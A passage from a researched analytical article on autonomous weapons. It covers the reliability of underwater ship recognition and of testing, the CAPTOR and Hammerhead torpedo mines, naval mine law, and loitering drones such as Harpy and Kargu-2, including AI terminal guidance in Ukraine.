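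Self-adjustment can also make the software less reliable. Several earlier methods were right about 72 per cent of the time when the researchers shuffled the clips, but only about 42 per cent when the clips arrived one ship after another, as they would at sea, because the software had adjusted itself to whichever ship was passing. Hu and colleagues avoid much of this problem by keeping their main networks fixed, but their system still updates part of its classifier and its threshold for rejecting unfamiliar ships. Such software could therefore behave differently three weeks after leaving port than it did when the navy tested it there.

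Recognising one particular ship is harder still. In *Open-Set Vessel Re-Identification from Underwater Ship-Radiated Noise*, Tyagi (2026) tested a network on recordings of 40 ships it had not trained on. When one of them made a new passage, the network ranked the correct ship first 25 per cent of the time, or 35 per cent when combined with a more traditional method. Earlier results had looked 16 to 21 points better because some supposedly separate recordings came from the same passage. Cao and colleagues got 53 per cent with 50 ships that their network had trained on. Tyagi concludes that the results support giving an analyst a shortlist, not identifying a ship outright. Carrying out an order to sink one named frigate would require much better recognition.

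Results are better for objects on the seabed, where a vehicle can use high-resolution imaging sonar. Moore, Hurt and Malof (2026), in *Improved Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery*, tested networks on a location left out of training. The best scored about 90 out of 100 on average precision, a measure of how many alarms are correct as the threshold for raising them is lowered. Two smaller networks from earlier research scored 55 and 57. Larger networks can therefore work in some places they were not trained on. But the researchers had reduced the harmless objects to about four for each target. Real seabeds contain far more clutter, so the same network would raise more false alarms there for each correct one.

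### When most alarms are false

When targets are scarce, even an accurate classifier can raise more false alarms than correct ones. In an invented example, a submarine hears 200 vessels during a patrol, one of which is hostile. Its classifier correctly flags 95 per cent of hostile vessels and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. On average, it will raise 0.95 correct alarms and 199 × 0.01 = 1.99 false ones. Only about 32 per cent of alarms (0.95 / 2.94) are therefore correct, so if the submarine fired at every alarm, about two in three of its targets would be harmless.

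Those error rates are lower than the ones in the public results. If the classifier wrongly flagged 10 per cent of harmless vessels, fewer than 5 per cent of its alarms would be right.

People face the same problem. British forces hunting San Luis among whales and old wrecks used about 50 torpedoes and never located her.

The software can reduce false alarms by checking each alarm a second time. If its errors on the two checks are independent, the false alarms fall to 0.02 and the correct ones to 0.90, so an alarm that passes both checks is right about 98 per cent of the time. However, the submarine then misses the hostile vessel about 10 per cent of the time instead of 5.

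But a freighter with the same engine as a warship will still have that engine a minute later, so the software may misidentify it again. The table changes only how often the software misidentifies a harmless vessel again after doing so once, and keeps the other numbers the same.

| Share of false alarms that recur on the second look | Chance that a twice-confirmed alarm is right |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent (independent errors) | 98 per cent |
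| 10 per cent | 82 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 48 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 31 per cent |

Tyagi points out that two parts of one recording share the same distance, speed and sea conditions, so agreement between them proves little. Looking from a different direction may help more. *How reliable is an embedding of the seabed?* (Horsley, Pizarro and colleagues, 2026) compared repeated sonar images of the same patches of a Norwegian coral reef, often taken from very different angles. Software classified each patch as coral or not. Its answers for the same patch had an agreement score of 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement, only slightly above the 0.31 expected if its errors had been independent.

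This suggests that a second look can sometimes be nearly as useful as the simple calculation assumes. But a reef stays still while a vehicle moves around it and looks very different in sonar from different angles, whereas a ship's engine produces much the same lines from every side. A radar or camera image would be a more independent check on the sound, although the submarine would have to raise a mast to get one.

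A navy can also make alarms more likely to be correct by limiting where the software may raise them. If 10 of 50 vessels in an area are hostile, an alarm from the same classifier's first look is correct about 96 per cent of the time. Commanders could reasonably argue that an enemy naval base in wartime is such an area. But they would need to know what traffic is there, and that can change after the vehicle has set out.

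### Three hundred firings without a failure

Testing can show how often a system fails, but showing that failures are rare takes many tests. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, give the standard formula for a series of tests with no failures:

N = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

Here c is the confidence required and p is the failure rate to be ruled out. For 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of firings fail, N is 299, because a system that failed 1 per cent of the time would complete 299 firings without a failure with a probability of 0.99<sup>299</sup>, just under 5 per cent. If one firing fails, the requirement rises to 473 firings. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) likewise finds that one more failure greatly increases the testing needed.

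At one a week, 299 firings would take nearly six years. Excalibur has one published torpedo launch, and by the same formula, one success rules out only failure rates above 95 per cent. The missile trials in Turkey, Australia and the United States total five launches from four types of aircraft. Even if all five had come from the same aircraft, its failure rate could still be as high as 45 per cent.

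Engineers know much more than this, because they have tested the parts separately and the Mk 48 and the AIM-120 have long records on crewed submarines and fighters. Nobody seriously believes that Excalibur's launcher fails 95 per cent of the time. But the new connections between an old weapon and a new vehicle have no such record, and a faulty connection disabled San Luis's torpedoes. The US Navy had a similar problem with its Mark 14 torpedo, which it had barely tested with live warheads before the Second World War because each one was expensive. The torpedo ran too deep and its exploders often failed, and the Navy needed almost two years of war to correct all the faults.

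The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. Three hundred launches from one vehicle on one calm range would provide little evidence of how a different vehicle would perform in a winter storm. For recognition software, 299 clips of the same ferry are closer to one independent test than to 299.

Tests of recognition are cheaper because they don't require firing a weapon. If software classified recordings of all 4,218 vessels in UniqueShip without mistaking any for an enemy warship, a navy could be 95 per cent confident that it would make that mistake with fewer than about 0.07 per cent of similar vessels in similar waters. Showing that the software would recognise the enemy is much harder, because there are far fewer warships to record. A navy might therefore be able to show that its software seldom attacks civilian ships long before it could show that the software is good at finding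 targets.

Ivrissimtzis and colleagues suggest a way to use this imbalance. They tested software that estimates shoppers' ages, where selling alcohol to a child is worse than asking an adult for identification. They set the threshold so that the software flagged every child in the test, then measured how many adults it stopped unnecessarily. A navy could set its threshold so that the software flagged no civilian ship as a warship in the test, then measure how many warships it still recognised. The researchers warn that choosing the threshold after seeing the results makes a system look better than it is, so the navy would need to confirm the result on new ships.

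### Simulation and gradual use

A simulator can run thousands of approaches overnight and include situations that a navy could not safely arrange, such as a hospital ship passing between the submarine and a frigate. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) argues that enough testing of a complete system may be feasible if developers have a realistic simulation they can trust. Simulation may be the only way to run enough tests of rare events.

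It is hard to know whether the simulation is realistic. *Heterogeneous 2D/1D Signal Representation Fusion for Underwater Acoustic Modulation Recognition* (2026), which covers identifying underwater communication signals, treats the difference between simulated samples and sea-trial data as a separate source of error, alongside noise and unfamiliar water. Experiments by Hu and colleagues suggest how large this difference may be. Their unadjusted network was right 68.8 per cent of the time on the Canadian recordings with simulated new sensors, noise and echoes, and 46.9 per cent of the time on real recordings from Spain. Part of the gap arises because the two tests used different ships and categories, but the simulated changes were probably also milder than the real ones.

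Simulations also leave out whatever their designers did not think of. An engineer modelling San Luis's torpedoes would have had no reason to include a cable connected the wrong way round.

Civil aviation deals with a similar shortage of tests by building up confidence in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that a new type of airliner may make about 1,000 test flights and then tens of millions of flights in service. The tests can't justify confidence in all of those flights, but they may justify confidence in the first six months with a few aircraft. Experience from those months then supports the next stage.

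A navy could do something similar by letting the software choose targets on patrol without being able to fire. The software would record each choice, and analysts would later check it against what the ship turned out to be. Every patrol would add evidence about civilian traffic at little extra cost. The method suits airliners better because they fly in much the same conditions from one year to the next, whereas an enemy will change its ships' routes and sounds once a war begins.

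### What counts as reliable enough

Weapons engineers do have numerical standards for some failures. The US military's standard for fuzes, the devices that set off a warhead, allows no more than a one-in-a-million chance that a fuze arms before it is meant to. Demonstrating this directly would take about three million live tests, which is impractical. Designers instead combine at least two independent safety features, so that a dangerous failure requires all of them to fail. As with a second sonar look, the calculated risk is valid only if no single cause can defeat them all.

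Public British guidance sets no comparable number for recognising targets. The UK Ministry of Defence's directive on the subject, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), includes reliability among its principles. *The UK's AI Principles*, a set of discussion cards on military ethics, defines reliability as performing intended functions consistently within defined limits, including in extreme conditions. Developers are supposed to choose measures of performance and provide evidence that the system meets them. According to a card titled *Principles into Practice*, suitable reliability depends on the requirements of the mission. The card includes a question about how to set the thresholds.

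Britain's Military Aviation Authority (2025) explained regulators' hesitation to go further in a notice about AI in military aircraft. It said that the risks may be hard to quantify and that it could not yet prescribe how to resolve them without "architectural mitigation", which means designing the rest of the system to contain the AI's mistakes. On an armed submarine, a separate and much simpler device could block weapon release outside a fixed area, however the recognition software had classified the target. Engineers could test that device thoroughly, but it would not prevent an attack on the wrong ship within the area.

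A useful standard for that remaining error would have to define what is being counted as well as set a percentage. "Fewer than 1 per cent wrong" could refer to clips, vessels or attacks. In the invented example, a classifier that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless vessels was wrong in two alarms out of three. A commander or a court would care most about the share of attacks that hit the wrong ship, and to estimate that share a navy must also know how many civilian ships will be in the area.

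## Naval mines that launch their own torpedoes

The US Navy began buying the Mk 60 CAPTOR, short for "encapsulated torpedo", in the 1970s, before reliable recognition software was available. The mine detected submarines by sound and launched a torpedo at them without a human order.

Ordinary sea mines also explode without an order. A contact mine goes off when a hull touches it, and an influence mine goes off when it detects a passing ship's magnetism, sound or effect on water pressure. Both need the ship to come close, whereas CAPTOR could send a torpedo after a submarine several kilometres away.

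### How CAPTOR worked

Aircraft, surface ships and submarines could all lay the mine. According to Military Periscope, a weapons reference service, it consisted of an anchor and a container that held a Mk 46 lightweight torpedo, a "threat analyzer" and a library of acoustic signatures. As the container sank, the anchor dropped to the sea floor. The container then floated upright above it at a depth planners had set. A row of these mines formed a barrier.

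An arming delay gave the vessel that laid the mine time to leave. The mine then listened for submarines. VP-4 Association's *mk 60 captor mine*, from a group connected with a US Navy patrol squadron, explains that the detection system ignored surface ships and the signatures of friendly submarines. When the mine detected a hostile submarine, the torpedo swam out of the capsule, searched with its own sonar and homed in.

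CAPTOR only had to tell submarines from surface ships, which is usually easier than telling a frigate from a freighter. A surface ship's propeller turns near the surface, where it tends to create bubbles that hiss as they collapse. Deeper water suppresses these bubbles, so a submerged submarine can often move without that noise.

Telling a hostile submarine from a friendly one was harder because it depended on the library of recorded signatures. A friendly submarine with a damaged propeller might no longer match its signature, and a neutral country's submarine might not be in the library. Planners could reduce this risk by keeping friendly submarines out of the area, but they had little control over neutral ones.

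CAPTOR operated at level 5, where software chooses the target within preset limits. People decided where to put the mine and what kind of vessel it should attack. They did not see the contact before launch, and the Mk 46 torpedo had no guidance wire for redirecting it. The VP-4 Association gives the torpedo a range of 8,000 yards (7.3 kilometres) at more than 28 knots, so a full run could last about eight and a half minutes.

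### A large stock that was never used in war

CAPTOR entered service in 1976 according to the naval analyst Truver in *Naval Mines and Mining*, or in 1979 according to the VP-4 Association. Production appears to have begun in 1978, which makes the later date more likely. The Navy planned to use the mines in a war with the Soviet Union to stop Soviet submarines from reaching the Atlantic through the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain.

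GAO's *Issues Identified in 21 Recently Published Major Weapon System Reports* (1980) concluded that the Navy needed more CAPTORs than it planned to buy. In its *Justification of Estimates for Fiscal Year 1984* (1983), the Navy asked for 300 for $105.4 million and planned to request another 475 the following year. The 300 mines would cost about $351,000 each, nearly twice what the same budget allowed for a Mk 46 torpedo alone. According to a Naval Submarine League article, this price and the mine's narrow purpose limited it to a few regions.

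Congress sometimes wanted more CAPTORs than the Navy did. In 1985 the House of Representatives added 150 to the Navy's request (Maritime Reporter, 1986). The budget figures are requests and additions, so adding them up doesn't give the number of mines delivered. Production seems to have ended in 1986. The National Research Council's *U.S. Naval Mines and Mining* (2001) describes the stock as large, but by then the Navy was withdrawing most of it as obsolescent, and it later retired the rest.

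There is little public evidence about how reliable CAPTOR was. In its 1980 review, the GAO listed reliability or technical problems for several other weapons but complained only about the quantity of CAPTOR mines. This is weak evidence in CAPTOR's favour, because the mine had been in service for a few years at most. Two decades later, the National Research Council found that the Navy was spending too little on maintaining its mines and that experts had long disputed the Navy's methods for estimating how well a minefield would work.

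The Navy also never used CAPTOR in combat. According to Truver, it last laid mines in a war in 1991, when four aircraft dropped a different type off Iraq. CAPTOR therefore shows that a navy was willing to buy a weapon that chose its own target, but not how often it would have chosen correctly among real submarines in wartime.

The Soviet Union's PMK-1 and China's Mao-5 also move towards their targets, using rockets to rise from the seabed. China may also have encapsulated torpedo mines, according to Marine Technology News, but the evidence for these is less certain. Estimates of each country's total number of mines are of little help here. Truver's *Modern Naval Mines* gives a range of 125,000 to a million for Russia alone, and most of those are probably much simpler weapons.

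### Hammerhead

The US Navy is now buying a successor to CAPTOR called Hammerhead. Janes' *General Dynamics Mission Systems to prototype Hammerhead encapsulated mine* describes it as a deep-water mine that will complement the Navy's existing shallow-water mines. Hammerhead holds a Mk 54, a newer lightweight torpedo modified for underwater launch.

Hammerhead works much like CAPTOR, with better sensors and electronics. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *General Dynamics to provide components to torpedo-based ocean mine for anti-submarine warfare* (2026) explains that its acoustic sensors detect and classify a submarine, and its onboard processor "determines whether a contact is hostile". A processor can compare a submarine's sound with a list of enemy types, but whether the submarine is hostile also depends on whether its country has entered the war, and someone has to supply and update that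 information.

Hammerhead has a communications module that can receive updates and report the mine's status. The module could matter more for human control than the improved sensors. A navy might use it to switch the mines off during a ceasefire or to remove a type of submarine from the target list. In principle, the navy could also require an order for each launch, although in the published descriptions the mine releases its torpedo once the processor finds a valid target.

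In 2001, before Hammerhead, the National Research Council recommended remote control for future mines and named an acoustic link as the main technology needed. Possible functions ranged from turning a mine on or off to adjusting the signatures it would attack. The controller could be a person or an autonomous device at the centre of the minefield, so a remotely controlled mine would not necessarily be under direct human control.

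General Dynamics won the original $92.9 million contract in September 2021, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics. Naval Today's *US Navy ups Hammerhead anti-submarine mine order to enhance undersea warfare* (2026) dates the award to 2022, perhaps because the company announced the work that March. If all its options are exercised, the contract could be worth more than $275.6 million.

The Navy has since moved towards production. ASDNews' *GDMS Awarded Modification to Deliver Hammerhead Encapsulated Effectors to US Navy* (2024) reported a $20.7 million order due for completion in June 2026. Early in 2026 the Navy placed another order, worth $21.5 million and due in January 2027. On 13 March it gave notice that it intended to buy more production units, according to Defaiya's *U.S. Navy Confirms Plans to Boost Production of Anti-Submarine Mines* (2026). Defence Blog's *U.S. Navy to increase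 production of anti-submarine mines* adds that the fleet needs the new units from fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, and that the Navy thinks only General Dynamics can deliver them in time.

Military Periscope describes Hammerhead as built for clandestine deployment by Orca, the large uncrewed submarine discussed earlier. Military & Aerospace Electronics says that surface ships and crewed submarines lay the mine today and that UUVs may do so in future. The second account is more consistent with Orca's delays.

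If Orca does lay Hammerheads, the two machines could carry out an attack with no person nearby at any point. The Navy would also depend on Orca's navigation for its record of where the mines are. An error of a few kilometres could put a mine on a route planners meant to leave open.

### A mine compared with a submarine lying in wait

An armed UUV could rest near the seabed, listen for a target and launch a torpedo. For the ship it attacked, it would hardly differ from a torpedo mine. But the people responsible for the UUV would have to make different decisions beforehand than those responsible for a mine. The table compares these decisions for CAPTOR and a hypothetical UUV with the 30-day endurance reported for Excalibur.

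| | CAPTOR | Armed UUV lying in wait |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the place | People planning the minefield | People choose an area, and software may choose positions within it |
| Movement | None until the torpedo leaves | About 4,000 km in 30 days at 3 knots |
| Time active | Weeks to months | Weeks, or longer if it mostly rests |
| Recall | No remote control after laying | Possible if a message arrives, and it can return at a set time |
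| Targets | Submerged vessels only | Whatever its software and weapon allow, including surface ships |

Mobility makes it harder to predict what the weapon will encounter. Planners could study the traffic at one spot before laying CAPTOR, whereas a UUV might follow a contact from an empty stretch of sea into a fishing ground. Its software could prevent this by enforcing a boundary, but only if the vehicle's position estimate was still accurate after weeks underwater.

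The same mobility can make a UUV safer. It can return when its patrol ends, whereas a navy has to find and recover a mine or wait for it to stop working. A UUV can also approach the surface to check for new orders. A navy could require it to do so every 12 hours and to disarm its weapon if it missed a check. Each check would risk revealing the vehicle, but the owner of a mine like CAPTOR did not have this option.

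Some weapons already fall between these two types. The American Mk 67 is an old torpedo with a mine in place of its warhead. A submarine launches it, and it travels to a chosen spot, settles on the bottom and waits. It can move only once, so its owner still knows roughly where it is. The National Research Council suggested that future mines might move from time to time to make them harder to find. Such a mine would be difficult to distinguish from a slow UUV.

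That classification has consequences in the United States, where the defence department's directive on autonomous weapons exempts mines.

### How far the precedent reaches

Supporters of armed UUVs can cite CAPTOR as a precedent. If the US Navy could leave hundreds of torpedoes in the sea to choose their own targets, putting the same torpedo on a vehicle that can return to port is a small step. On this view, navies accepted autonomous release decades ago, and the launch platform's ability to move is little reason to object to it now.

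The usual objection to comparing a mine with a submarine that searches for targets is that a minefield stays in one place and its owner can warn ships to avoid it. On this argument, anyone who enters has been told of the danger, so people delegate much less to the mine than to the submarine.

A torpedo mine stays in one place, but it can attack targets over a wide area. With a torpedo range of 7.3 kilometres, one CAPTOR mine could threaten nearly 170 square kilometres of sea if its sensors could detect targets at that distance. A contact mine threatens only the water its casing occupies. The difference in reach between CAPTOR and an armed uncrewed underwater vehicle is one of degree, since a vehicle that carried the same torpedo and stayed within a five-kilometre square would threaten about twice the area.

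The claim about warnings is also weaker in practice, because a navy that wants to sink submarines would rather surprise them. The Naval Submarine League article recommends laying mines from submarines because aircraft give away the minefield's location, and Hammerhead's planners want Orca to lay the mine secretly for the same reason. A declared minefield can still keep ships away without sinking any, and the National Research Council observes that an enemy who ignores a warning shares the responsibility for any losses.

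CAPTOR's narrow choice of targets is a much better reason to distinguish it from most armed UUVs. It attacked only submerged targets, which are nearly always military, so its designers avoided most of the problem of telling civilians from combatants. It was unlikely to hit a merchant ship or a ferry, but it could still have hit a neutral submarine or a submerged research vessel.

A UUV that attacked only submerged submarines, within a small area and for a limited time, would be close to the CAPTOR precedent, but one that attacked surface ships in a busy strait would not, even if it never moved. This suggests that the range of permitted targets matters more than whether the weapon has an engine, and that a navy relying on CAPTOR as a precedent should accept its limits too.

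Navies also may not have fully accepted these weapons. In 1864 the American admiral David Farragut wrote that he had always thought mines "unworthy of a chivalrous nation", but had reluctantly decided to use them because the enemy did. The National Research Council found that the US Navy still had little regard for mining in 2001, partly because mines select targets so crudely that they also restrict friendly ships. The Navy's objection was mainly practical, but it would apply equally to an armed UUV with poor recognition software.

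### The law of 1907

During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 and 1905, both sides laid mines that broke loose and drifted into shipping routes. China, which was neutral, told a peace conference at The Hague in 1907 that these mines had killed hundreds of its people. The conference adopted Hague Convention VIII, which remains the main treaty on naval mines.

The convention requires an anchored contact mine to become harmless as soon as it breaks loose. An unanchored contact mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it. Torpedoes must become harmless if they miss, so that they don't float about as mines. Navies usually design torpedoes to sink or switch off at the end of their run.

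Countries at war must also take "every possible precaution" for the safety of peaceful shipping. They must try to make their anchored mines harmless after a limited time. If they stop watching a minefield, they must notify shipowners and other governments of the danger zone as soon as military needs permit, which gives the navy that laid the mines much discretion over the timing. When the war ends, each country must do its utmost to remove its own mines.

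CAPTOR was anchored, but it was not a contact mine because it reacted to distant sounds. Read literally, the treaty's rules on mines therefore did not cover it, although the rule on torpedoes covered the Mk 46 inside. The treaty also applies only when every country in the war has joined it, and Russia never did.

Courts and lawyers have filled some of these gaps by treating the convention's purpose as part of customary law, which binds countries whether or not they have joined a treaty. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled on mines that the United States had laid near Nicaraguan ports without warning. The court held that laying mines where foreign ships have a right to pass, without any notice, breaches the humanitarian principles underlying the convention.

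The San Remo Manual of 1994, a restatement of the law of war at sea by lawyers and naval experts, extends the old rules to mines in general. It is not a treaty, but navies and governments often consult it. Under the manual, any mine must become harmless if it breaks loose or its owner otherwise loses control of it, and countries must record where they lay mines and provide safe alternative routes for neutral shipping.

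The manual also requires a country to give notice when it lays or activates armed mines, unless those mines "can only detonate against vessels which are military objectives". CAPTOR attacked only submarines, so its supporters could have claimed this exception. But "can only" is a very high standard. A mine whose classifier mistakes one civilian vessel in a thousand for a warship can detonate against a civilian vessel, so a navy using such software to attack surface ships would find it hard to justify keeping the minefield secret.

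### Applying mine law to a moving vehicle

None of these rules was written with armed uncrewed submarines in mind. In 2020 the international lawyers Hitoshi Nasu and David Letts asked whether a lethal autonomous vessel should count as a warship, a torpedo or a naval mine. The category matters because each brings different duties. The Newport Manual, which legal scholars published through the US Naval War College in 2023, covers mines, torpedoes and uncrewed systems.

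If an armed UUV counted as an unanchored mine, the one-hour rule could make long patrols unlawful. A UUV that stayed out of contact for a week would have to disarm itself after the first hour, unless its software could count as control by the person who sent it. Applying the rule literally seems too strict, because it was written in 1907 for objects that drift with the current, and a UUV that steers and stays within a boundary does not pose quite the same danger. But the underlying concern, that a weapon will remain dangerous after people can no longer influence it, applies well to a UUV that is out of contact.

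A torpedo must become harmless if it misses. This rule can be applied to a one-way attack drone by treating the drone as a torpedo, since it either hits something or misses. That approach works badly for a vehicle that launches a torpedo and then sails on, because the rule covers the torpedo but doesn't cover the vehicle that launched it.

The third option is to treat the UUV as a warship. The law of the sea defines a warship as having a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline. Some lawyers argue that both can be on shore. Warship status would give the UUV the right to take part in hostilities, but this reading of the definition is strained when the commander may be unable to reach the vehicle for days. A simpler answer is to treat the UUV as a weapon or equipment that a warship or naval command sends out. Whichever category applies, the navy must distinguish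 military targets from civilian ones and take precautions in attack.

Before a war begins, the law on mines also depends on whether somebody controls them. The National Research Council summarises the rules that American planners use. Controlled mines remain safe until somebody activates them, and a country may place them in international waters without notice if they don't interfere unreasonably with other uses of the sea. It may lay armed mines there before a conflict only in exceptional cases, and it must then give their location in advance and keep a presence nearby to warn approaching ships.

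If lawyers applied the same distinction to armed UUVs, a navy could station one in international waters during a crisis as long as the vehicle needed an order to become active. A vehicle already set to release weapons autonomously would require a public warning and a ship standing by, which would defeat the purpose of hiding it. Commanders would therefore have a reason to start with release on command and switch to autonomous release when fighting broke out. The message to switch could be very short, and VLF radio might carry it from shore to a vehicle near the surface.

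An armed uncrewed underwater vehicle (UUV) would be harder to deactivate reliably after a war than a CAPTOR, a moored mine that launches a torpedo. A country can use its records to find the CAPTORs it laid, but it may have only a rough idea of where a UUV has gone if the vehicle isn't transmitting. A UUV that misses the message announcing a ceasefire could attack a ship days later, unless its operators set an expiry date for its attack orders before launch.

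## Attack drones that are themselves the weapon

A one-way attack drone is itself the weapon, so it has nothing to release, unlike a torpedo mine, which stays behind when its torpedo leaves. People can decide on the attack at launch, for example by entering the coordinates of a bridge. They can also send the drone to an area and leave the decision until it commits to a target, meaning that it turns towards a particular object and begins its final run.

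Many one-way drones can circle while they wait for a target, so military writers also call them loitering munitions. Launch and commitment can therefore be hours apart. If an operator watching the video picks the target during the wait, the drone is at level 1, 2 or 3, like a jet that fires on command. If the software picks the target, the drone is at level 4 if somebody can still call off the attack, and at level 5 if the launch was the last human decision.

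Software can lock on to a target without choosing it. An operator marks a truck on the screen, and the software keeps the truck in view and steers the drone towards it. The software would be choosing if it decided which truck to attack, or whether to attack a truck at all. When a jet fires a missile, outsiders can at least ask who ordered the launch. A one-way drone is itself the weapon, so its attack involves no separate launch for them to ask about.

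### Harpy

Israel Aerospace Industries developed the Harpy in the 1980s to attack air-defence radars. It is a small propeller-driven drone that crews launch from a container on a truck. Before launch, the crew sets a search area and the types of radar to attack. The drone flies to the area and circles while its receiver scans for radar transmissions. When a signal matches one of the chosen types, the drone dives at the source. If the radar switches off during the dive, the Harpy can pull up and resume its search. It destroys itself if it finds no target before its fuel runs out.

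The Harpy is level 5 because nobody approves the individual attack. Israel has exported it to several countries, including China and India.

The Harpy resembles the anti-radiation missiles discussed earlier, but it can wait much longer for a target. A missile flies for minutes, and the crew that fires it usually has some reason to think a radar is there. A Harpy may attack a radar that arrived in the area after launch, in surroundings the crew never considered.

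Defenders of the Harpy can cite its narrow range of targets, as defenders of CAPTOR could. A missile battery's tracking radar transmits differently from an airport's radar, so the signal is good evidence of what the drone has found. But the signal doesn't show what is near the antenna, and it would be the same if an army parked the radar beside a school. Before launch, the crew would have to consider the risk to civilians nearby for every place in the area where a radar might appear.

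A later Israeli drone, the Harop, added a camera and a data link, which let an operator choose and attack targets that don't transmit anything, and break off a dive. The company had good reason to leave that choice to a human, because an image of a truck is much weaker evidence of a military target than the signal of a missile battery's radar. Recognition software has since improved enough that some designers are willing to let it judge the image.

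### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish drone with four rotors and an explosive charge. It became famous because of two sentences about fighting near Tripoli in March 2020, when forces of Libya's UN-recognised government drove back troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar.

In the report accompanying the *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), the UN panel wrote that uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down convoys and retreating fighters. The autonomous weapons, it wrote, "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, which it called "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". The International Committee of the Red Cross includes the full passage in its teaching case *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

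The experts did not say that a drone had killed people on its own, but many news outlets took their report to mean that this had happened for the first time. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) describes the episode as a possible use of autonomous weapons and notes that the report does not say for certain that they killed anyone. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) also notes this uncertainty about casualties.

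Because of the "or", crews flying ordinary armed drones by remote control could also have carried out some or all of the attacks. The wording covers what a weapon's makers or users programmed it to do, without describing what it did in a particular attack. "Find" suggests that the drone searched for its own target, but the experts gave no example in which it did.

Earlier material from STM, the Kargu's manufacturer, said that the drone used machine learning to select and engage targets, according to The Independent. After the UN report became news, STM denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to the Shephard Media headline *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. Neither statement is strong evidence, because STM was first selling a product and then answering an accusation. KPBS (2021) says the Kargu-2 can operate both autonomously and manually. If that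 is right, finding its wreckage in Libya would prove that somebody used the drone there, but not whether it was operating autonomously.

The experts were monitoring sanctions on Libya, including an arms embargo, so the arrival of a Turkish weapon in the country mattered much more for their work than who or what had picked its targets. The passage is a brief part of a 548-page report, and the United Nations declined to comment on it, according to a news story in the AI Incident Database. It is reasonable to believe that Kargu-2s took part in the fighting, but it is unknown whether any of them chose its own target there. Data stored in a recovered drone or testimony from the people who launched it might settle that question, but neither has become public.

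### Finishing an attack after the link fails

The war in Ukraine offers much more evidence, mostly about locking on. The most common attack drone there is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small craft that a pilot steers by watching its video feed through goggles or on a screen. Its radio link tends to fail near the end of the flight, because the target may carry a jammer and because hills and trees block the signal as the drone descends.

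Both sides lost large numbers of drones to jamming. In 2024 a Ukrainian official said that most FPV units hit their targets 30 to 50 per cent of the time and that new pilots might manage only 10 per cent, according to The Christian Science Monitor. The official mainly blamed jamming and predicted that AI-guided drones could reach about 80 per cent.

With onboard guidance, the pilot marks the target while the link still works, and the software steers the drone the rest of the way. This is typically the last 100 to 1,000 metres, according to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*. The Russians intercepted the video feed of one Ukrainian drone as it used this guidance. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes the drone locking on to its target and continuing after the signal failed.

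The best-known figures on the success of autonomous navigation come from *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report that Kateryna Bondar wrote for CSIS, a Washington think tank. Bondar interviewed dozens of officials, soldiers and manufacturers. She found that autonomous navigation had raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, and that units often needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These findings are not independent, because a drone that succeeds 12 per cent of the time needs about eight attempts on average, and one that succeeds 75 per cent of the time needs 1.3.

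The size of the gain depends on the pilot's skill. Bondar's starting point of 10–20 per cent is close to the 2024 figure for new pilots. A unit already hitting 30 to 50 per cent of the time would improve by a factor of 1.4 to 2.7, which is still large but smaller than the three- or fourfold gain in the CSIS report. Jamming may also have worsened between the two estimates. The report's measure of success is also generous, because Ukrainian forces expected these drones to strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than at an exact point.

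In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot with the call sign Mex recalls striking what seemed to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away. "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it," Mex said.

A hit rate measures how often a drone reaches its target, not whether the target should have been attacked. If a pilot or a recognition program marks an ambulance, guidance that works 80 per cent of the time will take the drone into it 80 per cent of the time. The figures from Ukraine are therefore good evidence that locking on works, but they offer almost no evidence about letting software choose targets.

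The technology has spread quickly. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a per cent of the nearly two million it built that year. Bondar estimated that the military wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have AI guidance, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Trench Art reports that small FPV drones got the software on a large scale in 2025 and that longer-range fixed-wing drones followed in 2026.

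Ukraine's long-range drones now use similar methods. According to the ministry's account in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026), they navigate without satellite positioning by comparing roads, rivers and terrain with stored satellite images. Near the target, they switch from manual guidance to autonomous control, and software searches the live video for military equipment. This goes further than following a box that a pilot has drawn, because an operator may choose an airfield while the software selects which aircraft there to hit.

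### Who picks the target in Ukraine

According to Bondar, "killer robots" had not reached the battlefield in Ukraine by March 2025, "at least not yet", as GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* put it. The CSIS report found that people still made the decisions to attack and could override the software. Russian designers described their Tyuvik attack drone in much the same way, according to *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a research group that tracks the fighting. By their account, operators determine the target and the drone then strikes it autonomously, which places it at level 2.

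Other drones have moved to level 3. StrategyPage's *AI Drones At War In Ukraine* (2026) describes the Hornet, a fixed-wing drone with a range of 150 kilometres. Its targeting software finds possible targets, and an operator confirms which are real. This confirmation may be a weak check. In *«Знайшов – уразив»*, a Radio Svoboda report on Ukrainian forces, Martyshchenko quotes praise for software that spots a target a kilometre away and puts a square round it when the person might not see it at all. An operator who has to confirm such a target is in little better a position than the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003.

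There are also claims that drones in this war have reached level 5, and they come from both directions.

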